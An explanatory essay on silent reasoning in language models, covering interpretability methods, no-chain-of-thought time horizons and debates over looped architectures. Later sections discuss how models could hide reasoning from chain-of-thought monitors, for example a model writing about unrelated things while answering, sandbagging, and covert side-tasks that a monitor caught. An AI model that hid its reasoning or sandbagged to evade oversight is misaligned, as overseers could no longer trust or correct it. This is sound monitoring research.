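Each pair of letters stands for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet. Counting from a = 1, o and y are 15 and 25, which average to 20, or t. Then f and j are 6 and 10, which average to 8, or h. The message is "There are three Rs in strawberry".

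Applying this rule takes only a few operations: find the positions of two letters, add them, halve the sum and convert it back into a letter. No pair depends on another, so a network could decode all 27 at once, though each forward pass only has to decode the next token of the answer. A model that can sometimes follow four or five lookups without writing out the steps almost certainly has enough layers to apply the rule.

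Finding the rule is harder. The word "step" appears twice in the example, once as "rtqwainr" and once as "mynzbhhx", with no pair in common, so the cipher isn't a fixed table of replacements. A model that only copied pairs from the example could decode 8 of the 27 letters and would get

T_E__ ___ ___EE __ __ ST___B___Y

To get the rest, the model has to notice that every letter of the original corresponds to two in the code, and then guess that the two are averaged. A model that can write out its reasoning may try several ideas in turn. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) used the same puzzle to introduce o1. In the published chain of thought, o1 counts 30 letters in the code and 15 in the original before it looks for a rule. A model that has to answer at once can test ideas only in parallel, and only if training has prepared it to do so.

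The letters may also have been hard for the model to read. Strings such as "oyekaijzdf" are rare in ordinary text, so a tokenizer will cut them into irregular pieces, and some cuts may fall in the middle of a pair. The model then has to recall how each piece is spelled and work out which letters form a pair before it can average them.

Scoring may also hide some ability. If a reply counts as correct only when the whole message is right, a model that decodes each letter correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, will succeed on about 6% of attempts. In a test of 20 attempts, it would get none right about 30% of the time.

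A success would have been hard to interpret as well, because the puzzle had been public for two years and a model could have memorized the answer. To learn more from this cipher, a tester could write new messages and make the task easier in stages:

- State the rule, so that the model doesn't have to find it.
- Put spaces between the pairs and between the letters in each pair.
- Replace the letters with their positions, so that "o y" becomes "15 25".
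- Ask for one letter of the message instead of all of it.

If accuracy rises sharply when the prompt states the rule, the model had trouble finding it. If accuracy rises sharply when spaces separate the letters, spelling was at least part of the problem. It would be surprising if Astra still failed to average two numbers and name the letter, but that would suggest too little practice with the operation more than too few layers.

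Once a model can reliably decode a single letter, a tester can use the cipher to measure serial computation. The tester keeps the encoded letter the same and adds lookups that depend on it, such as finding the letter in a table and following the links from there. Any further loss of accuracy then comes from the added steps. The tester can also compare the model's accuracy on this task with its accuracy when the prompt gives the decoded letter.

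## Locating the intermediate steps inside the network

Careful question design makes shortcuts less likely, but a correct answer doesn't rule them out. If a model names Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, someone with access to its weights can look for a representation of John Lennon in the vectors that pass between layers, then replace it with one of another musician and see whether the answer changes. With a closed model, usually only the developer can do this.

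### Reading a vector

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. A language model turns the vector h from its last layer into a prediction by calculating

p = softmax(W h),

where W gives every token in the vocabulary a score and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same formula to a vector from an earlier layer. In a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers, the middle layers often already had a good guess at the next token. After "GPT-3, an aut", for example, earlier layers favored "oreceptor" before later ones settled on "oregressive". nostalgebraist warned that the lens reveals only some of what a vector contains.

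The formula assumes that every layer represents a word in the same way. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that representations drift from layer to layer, and that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models. A tuned lens corrects for the drift by learning a separate translation from each layer to the last. But it is trained to match the model's final output, so it can miss an intermediate step, such as Lennon, and show only the final answer, Ono.

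A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a vector, such as which musician the vector represents. It needs labeled examples and a fixed list of possible answers. It can also compute part of the answer itself. If the vectors encode only song titles, a probe with enough training could learn to map *Imagine* to Lennon and output "Lennon" before the network has computed the musician. Testing the probe on songs outside its training data guards against this.

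*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) instead used the language model to describe its own vectors. The experimenter writes a second prompt with a few descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends it with a placeholder, x. They then replace the vector at x with the one under study and let the model continue. Given vectors from successive layers at the end of "Alexander the Great", the model first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

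Patchscopes requires no training and works better than the logit lens in early layers. However, the layers that run after the replacement can add information. The second run could turn a vector that means only "performer of *Imagine*" into one that means "Lennon", so Patchscopes may place a step in an earlier layer than the one where the network performs it in the original run.

### Changing a vector

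Finding a value in a vector doesn't show that the model used it. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), using a new tool called the Jacobian lens. It calculates

p = softmax(W J h),

leaving out a normalization step. The matrix J estimates how a small change to a vector at that layer affects what the model will output, now or later in the text, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the vector unchanged.

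When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the lens detected the word "Spanish" whether the task was to continue the passage or to name a famous author in its language. The researchers then replaced the Spanish component of the vectors with the French one. The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so only the author task depended on that component.

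A lens can also miss a value that the model uses. Sonnet 4.5 broke lines of text at about the right width while the lens showed no character count. When a question required the count, the lens showed numbers.

Activation patching tests whether a value inside the network affects the model's output. An experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies a vector from one run into the other at a chosen layer and position, then runs the remaining layers. The test is most informative when the experimenter predicts a specific new answer, because almost any damage to a network can make it wrong, but random damage is unlikely to produce the predicted answer. For example, given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider". When the researchers replaced the spider component with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6, the number of legs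 on an ant.

They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The predicted answer ranked first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The remaining trials are hard to interpret because the model may have reached its answer another way or the swap may have been too imprecise.

A swap could succeed only because the vector for "spider" already contained some of "8". To check, Anthropic's researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate value took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the intermediate value before working out the answer.

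*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, considers whether a model might skip the intermediate step. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general sense of Frenchness with the request for a capital and arrive at Paris without identifying France first. The reviewer thinks this is unlikely because of the difference in timing. However, when the reviewer replicated the core results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate value on some prompts. A tester should therefore compare the timing for each type of question.

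### The bridge first, then the answer

In the simple account of how a model answers a two-hop question, early layers at the position of the song title identify Lennon as the performer of *Imagine*. Attention in the middle layers then carries this information to the end of the prompt, where later layers retrieve his spouse's name.

Much of the evidence comes from Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*. They built 82,020 two-hop questions and removed those that a model could still answer without the song title or without the word "performer". They then used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which each entity became readable. The table gives the average layer for questions the model answered correctly.

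| Model | Layers | Bridge readable at the title | Answer readable at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |

The order was the same in all six models studied. But Patchscopes detected the bridge at the title in only 46% to 75% of these questions, depending on the model, so the averages leave out many correct answers.

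The researchers also examined questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts. They suspected that the bridge had appeared too late, after the layers that store the next fact. The timing modestly supports this idea. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failures, three layers later than in successes. In the other five models, the difference was about two layers or less, and in two of them the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failures.

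Stronger evidence comes from a method called back-patching, which takes a vector from a late layer, inserts it at the same position in an earlier layer, and runs the rest of the network again. This gives the vector a second pass through some of the layers, much as a looped model does. Across the models and the two positions tested, back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of failures.

Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any combination of layers produced the right answer, so these rates measure how often at least one repair exists. A 32-layer model has 496 ways to move a vector to an earlier layer, and a few may succeed by luck. Inserting unrelated vectors would give a useful baseline. In the Llama models, moving the vector at the end of the prompt worked better than moving the one at the title, so a late first hop is probably not the main cause of every failure.

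### Answers that appear before their bridges

Longer chains fit the simple account less well. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four hops, using two models that had answered the full questions and all the single facts correctly. The final answer could become readable before the bridge entities, which the paper calls layer-order inversion. The table gives the average layer at which each item first became readable, before any filtering of the results.

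| Model | Hops | First bridge, at the subject | Final answer, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J 6B | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On average, the answer became readable before the first bridge only for Llama 3 on four-hop questions. This reversed order is clearer at the end of the prompt, where both models' final answers to four-hop questions became readable before any of the bridges did.

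Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many loosely related items at once, including possible final answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. On this view, the simple account describes only the most common way models reach an answer.

However, an answer that appears at layer 4 may only be a guess. The wording of a question can make a few answers likely before the network has followed the chain, and later layers may then confirm one of them. Patchscopes is also noisy in early layers, and a single accidental match can make an answer seem to appear earlier than it does. The researchers filtered out suspicious matches and still found the inversion in Llama 3's four-hop questions. But unlike Biran and colleagues, they did not remove questions with shortcuts, so the model may have answered some questions correctly without following the chain.

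Another experiment tested which vectors affected the answer. In GPT-J, interfering with early layers near the end of the prompt did more damage than interfering at the subject, especially on longer chains. In Llama 3, the stronger model, the subject mattered much more. Early guesses therefore seem to influence GPT-J's answers, while Llama 3 relies more on information that starts from the subject.

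The layer numbers are rough. For two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, Biran and colleagues found the bridge at layer 8.9, while Liu and colleagues, using nearly the same method on different questions, found it at layer 4.6.

### Step by step or directly

Even on two-hop questions, researchers can't always detect the intermediate value inside the model. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for it with the logit lens on the tasks they had used to measure the compositionality gap. When Llama 3 3B translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared. About 82% of individual answers had either a strong sign of the intermediate value or almost none.

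Patching confirmed some of the difference. Suppose one prompt asks for the opposite of "hot" in Spanish and another asks for the opposite of "fast" in German. If a vector from the German run contains "slow", inserting it into the Spanish run should make "lento" more likely, although neither prompt asks for that word. On average, these swaps had the predicted effect, but they had much less effect on answers without a readable intermediate value.

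Training may have made the direct route available for some tasks. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how well adding one fixed shift to any input's vector produced the vector for its answer. The better this worked, the weaker the signs of an intermediate value (r² = 0.65 across tasks). This is only a correlation, and all the answers to the film question are years, so a fixed shift might land near them without identifying the right one. The route a model took had little relation to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so a model can do well on two-hop questions while taking two detectable steps on few of them.

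There is more evidence for separate steps when the task combines two operations. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 such tasks in four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. One task was to give a word's opposite with a capital letter, so that "fast" becomes "Slow". The model had to infer the task from five examples, and the researchers blocked its attention to them from a chosen layer onward. The model tended to answer "slow" when the block began at an early layer, and answered "Slow" when it began later.

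That experiment locates the layers where a model picks up each rule from the examples, but the model may apply the rule in different layers. For the second question, Yang and colleagues used the logit lens and found that the intermediate answer usually peaked in the middle layers before the final answer overtook it. Their tasks included opposites in Spanish, for which Khandelwal and Pavlick also found separate steps. But many of the operations were simple, such as changing a capital letter or choosing the last item in a list, and probably need fewer layers than recalling a fact.

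### How far ahead the vectors look

The same methods can test whether a model that writes a chain of thought already has the answer before it finishes writing. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes called Tele-Lens on vectors taken from all parts of the written chains. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-weight model that they had trained on the study's 12 tasks.

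One task was to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. As the smaller model worked through the list in writing, the probe's accuracy stayed near chance (50%) until the end, rising from 51% after the second-to-last digit to 97% after the last. Results for Qwen3-32B were almost the same. The probes found no sign that these models counted ahead, though this was possible in principle because the whole list was in the prompt from the start.

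On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the chain. These early predictions were less accurate than the model's own answers without a chain. Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a finished plan. The probes predicted the wording only a short way ahead. For the smaller model, the right token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally declined after that.

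If a probe can't find the answer to a task like counting before the model writes out its steps, that is evidence that the model uses those steps to compute the answer. It's weaker evidence about how much the model could compute without writing, because a model that is free to write has little need to compute the answer early. A probe that reads one vector at a time would also miss an answer spread over several positions.

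### Why many layers give only a few hops

A single hop involves several operations. The outside review of Anthropic's work describes how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Attention first combines "Michael" with "Jordan". Feedforward layers then recall many facts about him at the "Jordan" position, including basketball and Chicago, before the model has reached the word "sport". Later, attention brings the relevant fact to the end of the sentence. If the result is the subject of another question, the network has to recall facts about it and select one, using the remaining layers.

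An arithmetic example in Opus 4.5 gives a rough idea of how many layers each step takes. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens found 21, 42 and 49 in that order, and patching confirmed that these values mattered at the same depths. With the network's depth scaled to 100 layers, the lens's top reading became 21 at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. If each step takes 8% of the depth and the first isn't finished until 71% of the way through, the network can complete only a few steps. This is one example, though, and a step of arithmetic may take more or fewer layers than recalling a fact.

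Where a network stores facts may further limit which chains of facts it can follow. Each hop leaves fewer layers for looking up the next fact, so a model would need copies of many facts at several depths to follow chains in any order.

There is good evidence for the order of the steps in many two-hop questions, and swaps show that models often use the intermediate value. The claim that chains fail because a fact is stored too early is an inference, mainly from back-patching. It can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 8B still failed to combine invented facts that researchers had trained into its layers in the right order. The number of layers per hop is also uncertain. In Llama 3 70B, the average layers at which the bridge and the answer became readable were only 3.6 apart, but the two averages cover different sets of questions. The difference therefore doesn't measure how many layers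 a hop takes or show that the model's 80 layers have room for many hops.

Except for Anthropic's experiments on Claude, all these measurements come from open models, most of which are several years old and have fewer than 15 billion weights. None covers GPT-6 Astra, which may manage four or five lookups because it stores facts at more depths, needs fewer layers for each hop, or links more facts directly. Behavioral tests can't easily distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI could by swapping the intermediate values one at a time.

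## Comparing models over time and explaining the growth

Swapping a value inside a network can show how one model reached one answer, but tracking how fast silent ability is growing requires a measure that stays the same as models change. Accuracy alone isn't a good one because it depends on how hard the problems are. Greenblatt's competition problems clearly separated Claude Opus 4.5 from GPT-4, but both would have scored near zero on a much harder set, which would have hidden the progress between them.

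One solution is to rate each problem by how long people need to solve it. A model's 50% time horizon is the human solving time at which the model gets half of the problems right. Its no-CoT time horizon is the same measure when it has to answer without a chain of thought.

### Turning accuracy into minutes

Suppose a model attempts 600 math problems without a chain of thought, 100 of each length, with these results:

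| Minutes people need | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems the model solves | 92 | 82 | 62 | 38 | 18 | 8 |

A researcher fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% toward zero as the problems get longer:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t))

Here P(t) is the chance that the model solves a problem that takes people t minutes, a reflects the model's overall ability, and b is how steeply success falls each time the problems double in length. The best fit to the table is about a = 1.5 and b = 1. P(t) is 50% when a − b log₂ t = 0, so log₂ t = 1.5 and t is about 2.8 minutes. The curve gives this value by interpolating between the two-minute and four-minute problems, since the table has none that take 2.8 minutes.

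The same curve gives an 80% horizon of only 1.1 minutes, so horizons for different success rates aren't comparable. The range of problem lengths also matters. If the longest problem had taken four minutes, a much stronger model might have solved nearly all the problems, and its horizon would then have depended on the assumed shape of the curve rather than on any problem it had attempted.

### Greenblatt's trend

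In a separate December 2025 post, Greenblatt applied this method to his competition problems. He found that Opus 4.5 had a no-CoT horizon of about 3.5 minutes and that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every nine months.

Nobody had timed people on these problems, so Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 reason about each one and estimate how long a typical AIME contestant would take. The 3.5-minute figure therefore applies to strong high school students, and most adults would need far longer.

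If every estimate were twice as long as it should be, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would really be 1.75 minutes, but the doubling time would still be nine months. An error that grows with difficulty would be worse. If Opus 4.5 judged short problems correctly but doubled the time for long ones, newer models would seem to improve faster than they do, because they are the ones that solve the long problems. Opus 4.5 might also rate problems as quick because it finds them easy, which would make its own curve steeper than one fitted to real timings.

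### Half an hour for GPT-6 Astra

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a no-CoT horizon of 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra on mathematics competition problems, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). This 8.6-fold increase is slightly more than three doublings, which would have taken over two years at nine months per doubling. If Greenblatt's trend had continued, the best no-CoT horizon would have been about seven minutes when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026.

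OpenAI saw a change in the same direction in its own tests with reasoning turned off. Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numeric answer. The tasks requiring an immediate answer are the most informative because the model can't write out its working in a tool call or the visible reply. OpenAI had no plans to offer customers a setting that turns reasoning off.

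AISI warned that its estimate might be too high because of contamination (test problems or close copies of them in the training data). It also had limited time for its tests.

A rough calculation shows how much memorization would explain the result. Suppose Astra's real horizon were still 3.6 minutes, and its curve had the same slope as the one in the example above. It would then solve only about 4% of 31-minute problems by working them out. To get half of them right, it would need to have memorized the answers to about 48%. That is a lot, but less memorization could still distort the figure. If Astra had memorized 30% of the answers, a real horizon of 16 minutes would be measured as 31 minutes.

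Memorization doesn't explain Astra's lead over Sol on the prompts that Subramani had just made up. Astra also had a large lead in MBaert's mental arithmetic tests. It seems safe to conclude that silent ability rose a great deal with this model, but the estimate of a 30.9-minute rise is less reliable. A better estimate would need new competition problems, written after Astra's training ended, and measurements of how long real contestants take to solve them.

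AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) gives reasons for concern about oversight beyond Astra's horizon. It reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. AISI also found that Astra's written reasoning was more compressed and contained more unclear phrases, although people could generally still follow it.

### Half-hour problems and two-minute questions

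A model with a horizon of 30.9 minutes and the slope from the example should solve about 98% of problems that take people two minutes. But Astra answered Subramani's longest airport question correctly only 20% of the time, even though people who know the facts could answer it within two minutes.

The two results are compatible because the horizon applies only to the kind of problem AISI used. People solving a math problem spend time reading it, trying ideas that fail, calculating by hand and checking the result, and much of this work doesn't have to happen in order.

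One example question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. One way to answer it is to start by dividing 999 by 2, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 and 30, ignoring remainders, which gives 499, 333, 199, 166, 99, 66 and 33. Adding the first three results, subtracting the next three and adding the last gives 733 numbers that are divisible by at least one of 2, 3 and 5, which leaves 266 that aren't.

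A person does the seven divisions one at a time and may need several minutes, but a network can do them all at once because none depends on another. The longest chain of dependent steps is then a division, a combined sum and a subtraction. A model that has seen many such problems may also know that 8 out of every 30 consecutive numbers remain, which shortens the work further.

The airport question is the opposite case. It requires six lookups that each take a person only a second or two, but each lookup needs the result of the one before. A network therefore can't do them in parallel, and every lookup uses up layers.

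Minutes are therefore a reasonable way to compare models on the same kind of problem, but a poor way to count serial steps. A horizon measured on chains of facts would be much shorter than one measured on competition math, even for the same model and the same people. A 30-minute horizon also doesn't mean Astra can silently do half an hour of any human work.

### What OpenAI found about the causes

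In November 2026 Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of how silent ability and related properties change during a model's development. They measured no-CoT capability and CoT controllability as proxies for how well people can monitor a chain of thought. CoT controllability is a model's ability to change its written reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words.

They examined four possible influences:

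| Influence | Main effect reported |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity of the base model | better reasoning without a chain |
| Some changes of architecture | better reasoning without a chain |
| Reinforcement learning | can increase control over the chain |
| Training on text written by models | can increase control over the chain |

A base model is a model that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. Its perplexity on a text of N tokens is

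perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

The way base models are trained may explain why lower perplexity would go with more silent reasoning. A base model has to predict each token in a single forward pass, and people often write down results without showing how they got them. If a solution sheet states only that the answer to the divisibility question is 266, a model can predict "266" with confidence only by remembering it or working it out silently. Training that lowers perplexity therefore rewards silent computation. Perplexity also falls as a model learns more facts and more about style.

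If this explanation is right, a company couldn't easily avoid the growth of silent ability, because it would have to give up some of the improvement in text prediction, one of the main things that make a new model useful. The explanation also fits the strong correlation with perplexity that draganover describes, although a correlation among released models can't separate perplexity from the other things developers changed at the same time.

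Pachocki and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as their intelligence increases.

### Control over the chain

Both measures rose sharply in Astra, so they are harder to separate there than in the study. OpenAI gave its models ordinary test questions along with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to alternate between capital and lowercase letters. When chains of thought were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of them. Sol managed this in 16.1% of its chains, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%.

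In one of these questions, Astra had to name the official known as "the masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything else. It wrote only about sunlight on a desk and a mug near a window in its chain of thought, then answered correctly. It could do this because the question required only recall, whereas an unrelated chain of thought would not have helped on a problem that needed written steps.

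A model has more freedom to change what it writes when it doesn't need the writing to reach the answer, so no-CoT ability makes some kinds of control over its writing possible. OpenAI found that the increases in control and no-CoT ability were correlated, but hadn't established what caused either.

Astra's control over its chain of thought grew especially during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI hadn't seen in earlier models. In ruling out causes, the company was fairly confident that training hadn't put significant direct pressure on the content of the chains, and quite confident that architectural changes didn't explain the difference in control. The conclusion about architecture doesn't extend to reasoning without a chain of thought, and the November study found that some architectural changes do improve that kind of reasoning.

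### The dispute over looping

Two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. According to Raschka, OpenAI had not confirmed this. Pachocki responded that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

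Two months later, a study he published with colleagues listed some architectural changes among the things that improve silent reasoning. The two claims may be compatible, since silent ability could grow with better text prediction even without such changes, and grow faster with certain designs. But his September statement isn't evidence that looping has no effect.

Raschka thinks Astra probably uses some form of looping, but doubts that this is why its reasoning has become harder to monitor. He notes that the factor of two could equally mean that OpenAI used twice as many ordinary layers. He attributes most of Astra's success to better training methods and data.

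His main argument is that although Astra's chains use fewer tokens than Sol's at the same accuracy, stronger models have long used fewer tokens than weaker ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model from the same family as Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and few people would say this makes Sol much harder to interpret. He compares Astra to a well-prepared student who needs less scratch paper in an exam because he makes fewer mistakes.

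OpenAI's tests support part of this. OpenAI found that most of the drop in monitorability came from shorter chains, including more that were empty or nearly empty, and that the gap with Sol narrowed among longer chains. In a few tests, however, Astra's chains revealed less than Sol's even at the same length.

A student may need less paper because he makes fewer false starts or because he does more of the steps in his head, and either could explain the shorter chains of thought. People who monitor models have much more reason to worry about the second. Counting tokens can't distinguish between the two, but tests without a chain of thought can, and Astra did far better than Sol on such tests.

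Little research directly addresses whether recurrence shortens written reasoning. Raschka describes an August 2026 experiment with a model of a billion weights that fed its final vector for each token into the next forward pass. The model wrote shorter chains of reasoning on MATH-500 without losing accuracy, but the effect disappeared after the researchers trained it to follow instructions. They also didn't test whether adding layers would have shortened the chains as much. This kind of recurrence runs from token to token, so the result may not apply to a model that repeats its layers within one pass.

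### Repeated access to stored facts

Subramani, arguing the other side, came to suspect that looping is especially good for silent serial work after puzzling over how Astra could do so much more than earlier models with so little extra depth. He thinks calling a model "more intelligent" doesn't explain the change, because some specific mechanism must let it retrieve more facts in order and work with them.

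His proposed mechanism is that a looped model gets several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. Suppose a model has 60 layers, and a question needs facts stored at layers 40, 20 and 50, in that order. Without looping, the model retrieves the first fact at layer 40, when it has already passed layer 20, so it completes only one lookup. If it runs the layers twice, it can retrieve the second fact on the 80th layer application and the third on the 110th, so doubling the depth triples the number of lookups in this example.

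That example is more favorable than most. If facts sit at random depths and a lookup takes no layers of its own, a model will complete about 1.7 lookups on average in one round and 3.7 in two. Under the same assumptions, an unlooped model with 120 different layers would still average 1.7 if it stored each fact once, because it would pass each fact only once. It could match the looped model by storing copies of its facts at several depths, but it would have to learn every copy.

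Other evidence makes the mechanism plausible. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), a study of looped transformers, argues that ordinary transformers tie knowledge to specific layers, and that repeating the layers gives more flexible access to it within a single pass. Back-patching, which also runs a vector through some of the layers a second time, supports the same explanation. But access to facts can't be the only obstacle, since Llama 3 8B failed to combine invented facts even when its layers held them in the right order.

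Subramani also suggests that looping helps because it passes back far more information than a token can hold. This is an advantage over a written chain of thought, but not over an ordinary model of the same depth, where the residual stream carries just as much information from one layer to the next.

Looping may also improve text prediction, so it is hard to treat perplexity and architecture as competing explanations. Raschka describes *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that matched looped and ordinary models on compute per token, number of weights and cache size. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well. If Astra is looped, part of its silent ability could come from better text prediction that looping let it reach with less training compute.

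To separate the effects, a developer could train a looped model and an unlooped one to the same perplexity and total depth, then compare how well they follow chains of facts without written reasoning. If Subramani is right, the looped model should do clearly better on chains whose facts an ordinary model stores in an unhelpful order. It should have little advantage on lookup tables in the prompt, which don't require stored facts.

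### Why ability can outrun depth

The horizon grows 8.6-fold between two models, while depth has at most doubled since 2023. Part of this apparent mismatch comes from measuring them in different units.

The two models differ much less in hops than in minutes. Subramani estimates two or three hops for Sol and four or five for Astra, a difference of roughly a factor of two. These estimates rest on few prompts, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much deeper Astra is than Sol. Still, they suggest that much of the 8.6-fold increase in minutes reflects parallel work, better recognition of familiar problem types and possibly some memorization, rather than 8.6 times as many sequential steps.

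A modest increase in depth can also greatly increase the number of steps a model can perform if it merges them by doubling. Going from three rounds to six, for example, raises the number of steps from 8 to 64. However, there is no evidence that Astra solves competition problems this way, and many of them don't have the structure that doubling requires.

The rest of the explanation is probably that earlier models left most of the depth their layers allowed unused, so later models could improve without a higher upper bound on depth. GPT-4 did hardly better than guessing on Greenblatt's two-hop questions, although even a few dozen layers are enough for two lookups.

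This makes Pachocki's comparison less reassuring than it may sound. A limit on depth constrains what a model can do silently, but a model that had used only a small part of its limit could improve for years before reaching it. For the same reason, we can't infer much from Astra's rise about how soon the growth will stop. Estimating that would require knowing how many layers Astra uses per hop, which only OpenAI could measure directly.

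Better text prediction has the most direct support of the candidate causes, because the November study tested it and it doesn't depend on an unconfirmed detail of Astra's design. Looping is also a credible cause of the gain in hops. Nothing published so far shows how much each contributed.

### Growth with a chain of thought

Models have also improved quickly on tasks where they can write and use tools as they work. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, reports that the 50% horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 on its original set of tasks, which come mostly from software and research.

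AISI has estimated a faster trend for cybersecurity. In February 2026, it found that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the 80% horizon of leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models emerged in late 2024.

| Tasks | Written reasoning | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (Greenblatt) | no | 50% | about 9 months | 2.5 times |
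| METR's original tasks | yes | 50% | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | yes | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

The two trends cover different periods as well as different tasks. METR's trend begins years before companies trained models to reason at length. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki recalls that in mid-2023 OpenAI first became confident it could scale up this training. AISI's trend covers only the time since such models came into use, so one would expect it to be steeper.

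All these rates are uncertain. AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months as recently as November 2025, and two models released after its February estimate, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the new trend predicted. METR notes that its trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. In the January 2026 version of its test, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Greenblatt's reliance on estimated times is therefore not very unusual, though METR at least has some timed long tasks to check its estimates against.

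Taken at face value, the figures suggest that until late 2025 models were gaining ability faster with writing than without it. If the first two rates in the table applied to the same tasks, the advantage of writing would have grown by about 30% a year. Astra broke this pattern, improving in silent ability much more than a single release normally would. From one model, we can't tell whether the trend has changed or OpenAI made several years' progress at once.

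The fairest comparison is to give one model the same problems with and without a chain of thought. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon on mathematics was much longer with a chain of thought than without. Anthropic didn't publish the two figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was or compare it with later models.

### What a limited forward pass protects

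Anthropic built a safety argument on this difference. It had little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning, and made the weaker claim that Mythos Preview doesn't seem to reliably hide or misrepresent the step-by-step reasoning it does in its written chain. If the chain omits a topic, the model can think about that topic only within single forward passes, which limits how sophisticated the hidden reasoning can be.

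Several findings support the claim. When Anthropic replaced the model's written reasoning with a paraphrase, the model did no worse on math problems, so it didn't depend on a code hidden in the original wording. The model gained a little from filler tokens, but Anthropic considers the computation they allow almost strictly parallel and much weaker than ordinary written reasoning.

A technical error had let the reward software see the model's chain of thought in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, and Anthropic didn't know whether this had significantly affected the model's reasoning. Anthropic also hadn't broadly tested which harmful tasks a model can do without a chain of thought. It noted that subtle sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) may not need many steps. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging takes zero to three hops, undetectable sandbagging takes more, and escaping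 a company's control takes many.

The argument offers less protection as models become able to do more in a single pass. The best published estimate of a no-CoT horizon on mathematics rose from a few minutes in April to half an hour by September. Anthropic's reasoning about the model it tested may still be correct, but another developer can't apply the conclusion to a model like Astra without measuring what that model can do without CoT.

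OpenAI's tests show that there is still a limit to how much reasoning Astra can hide. OpenAI gave Astra math problems that it normally needed 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to work on them secretly while doing a programming task. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions always detected the secret work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that require less reasoning.

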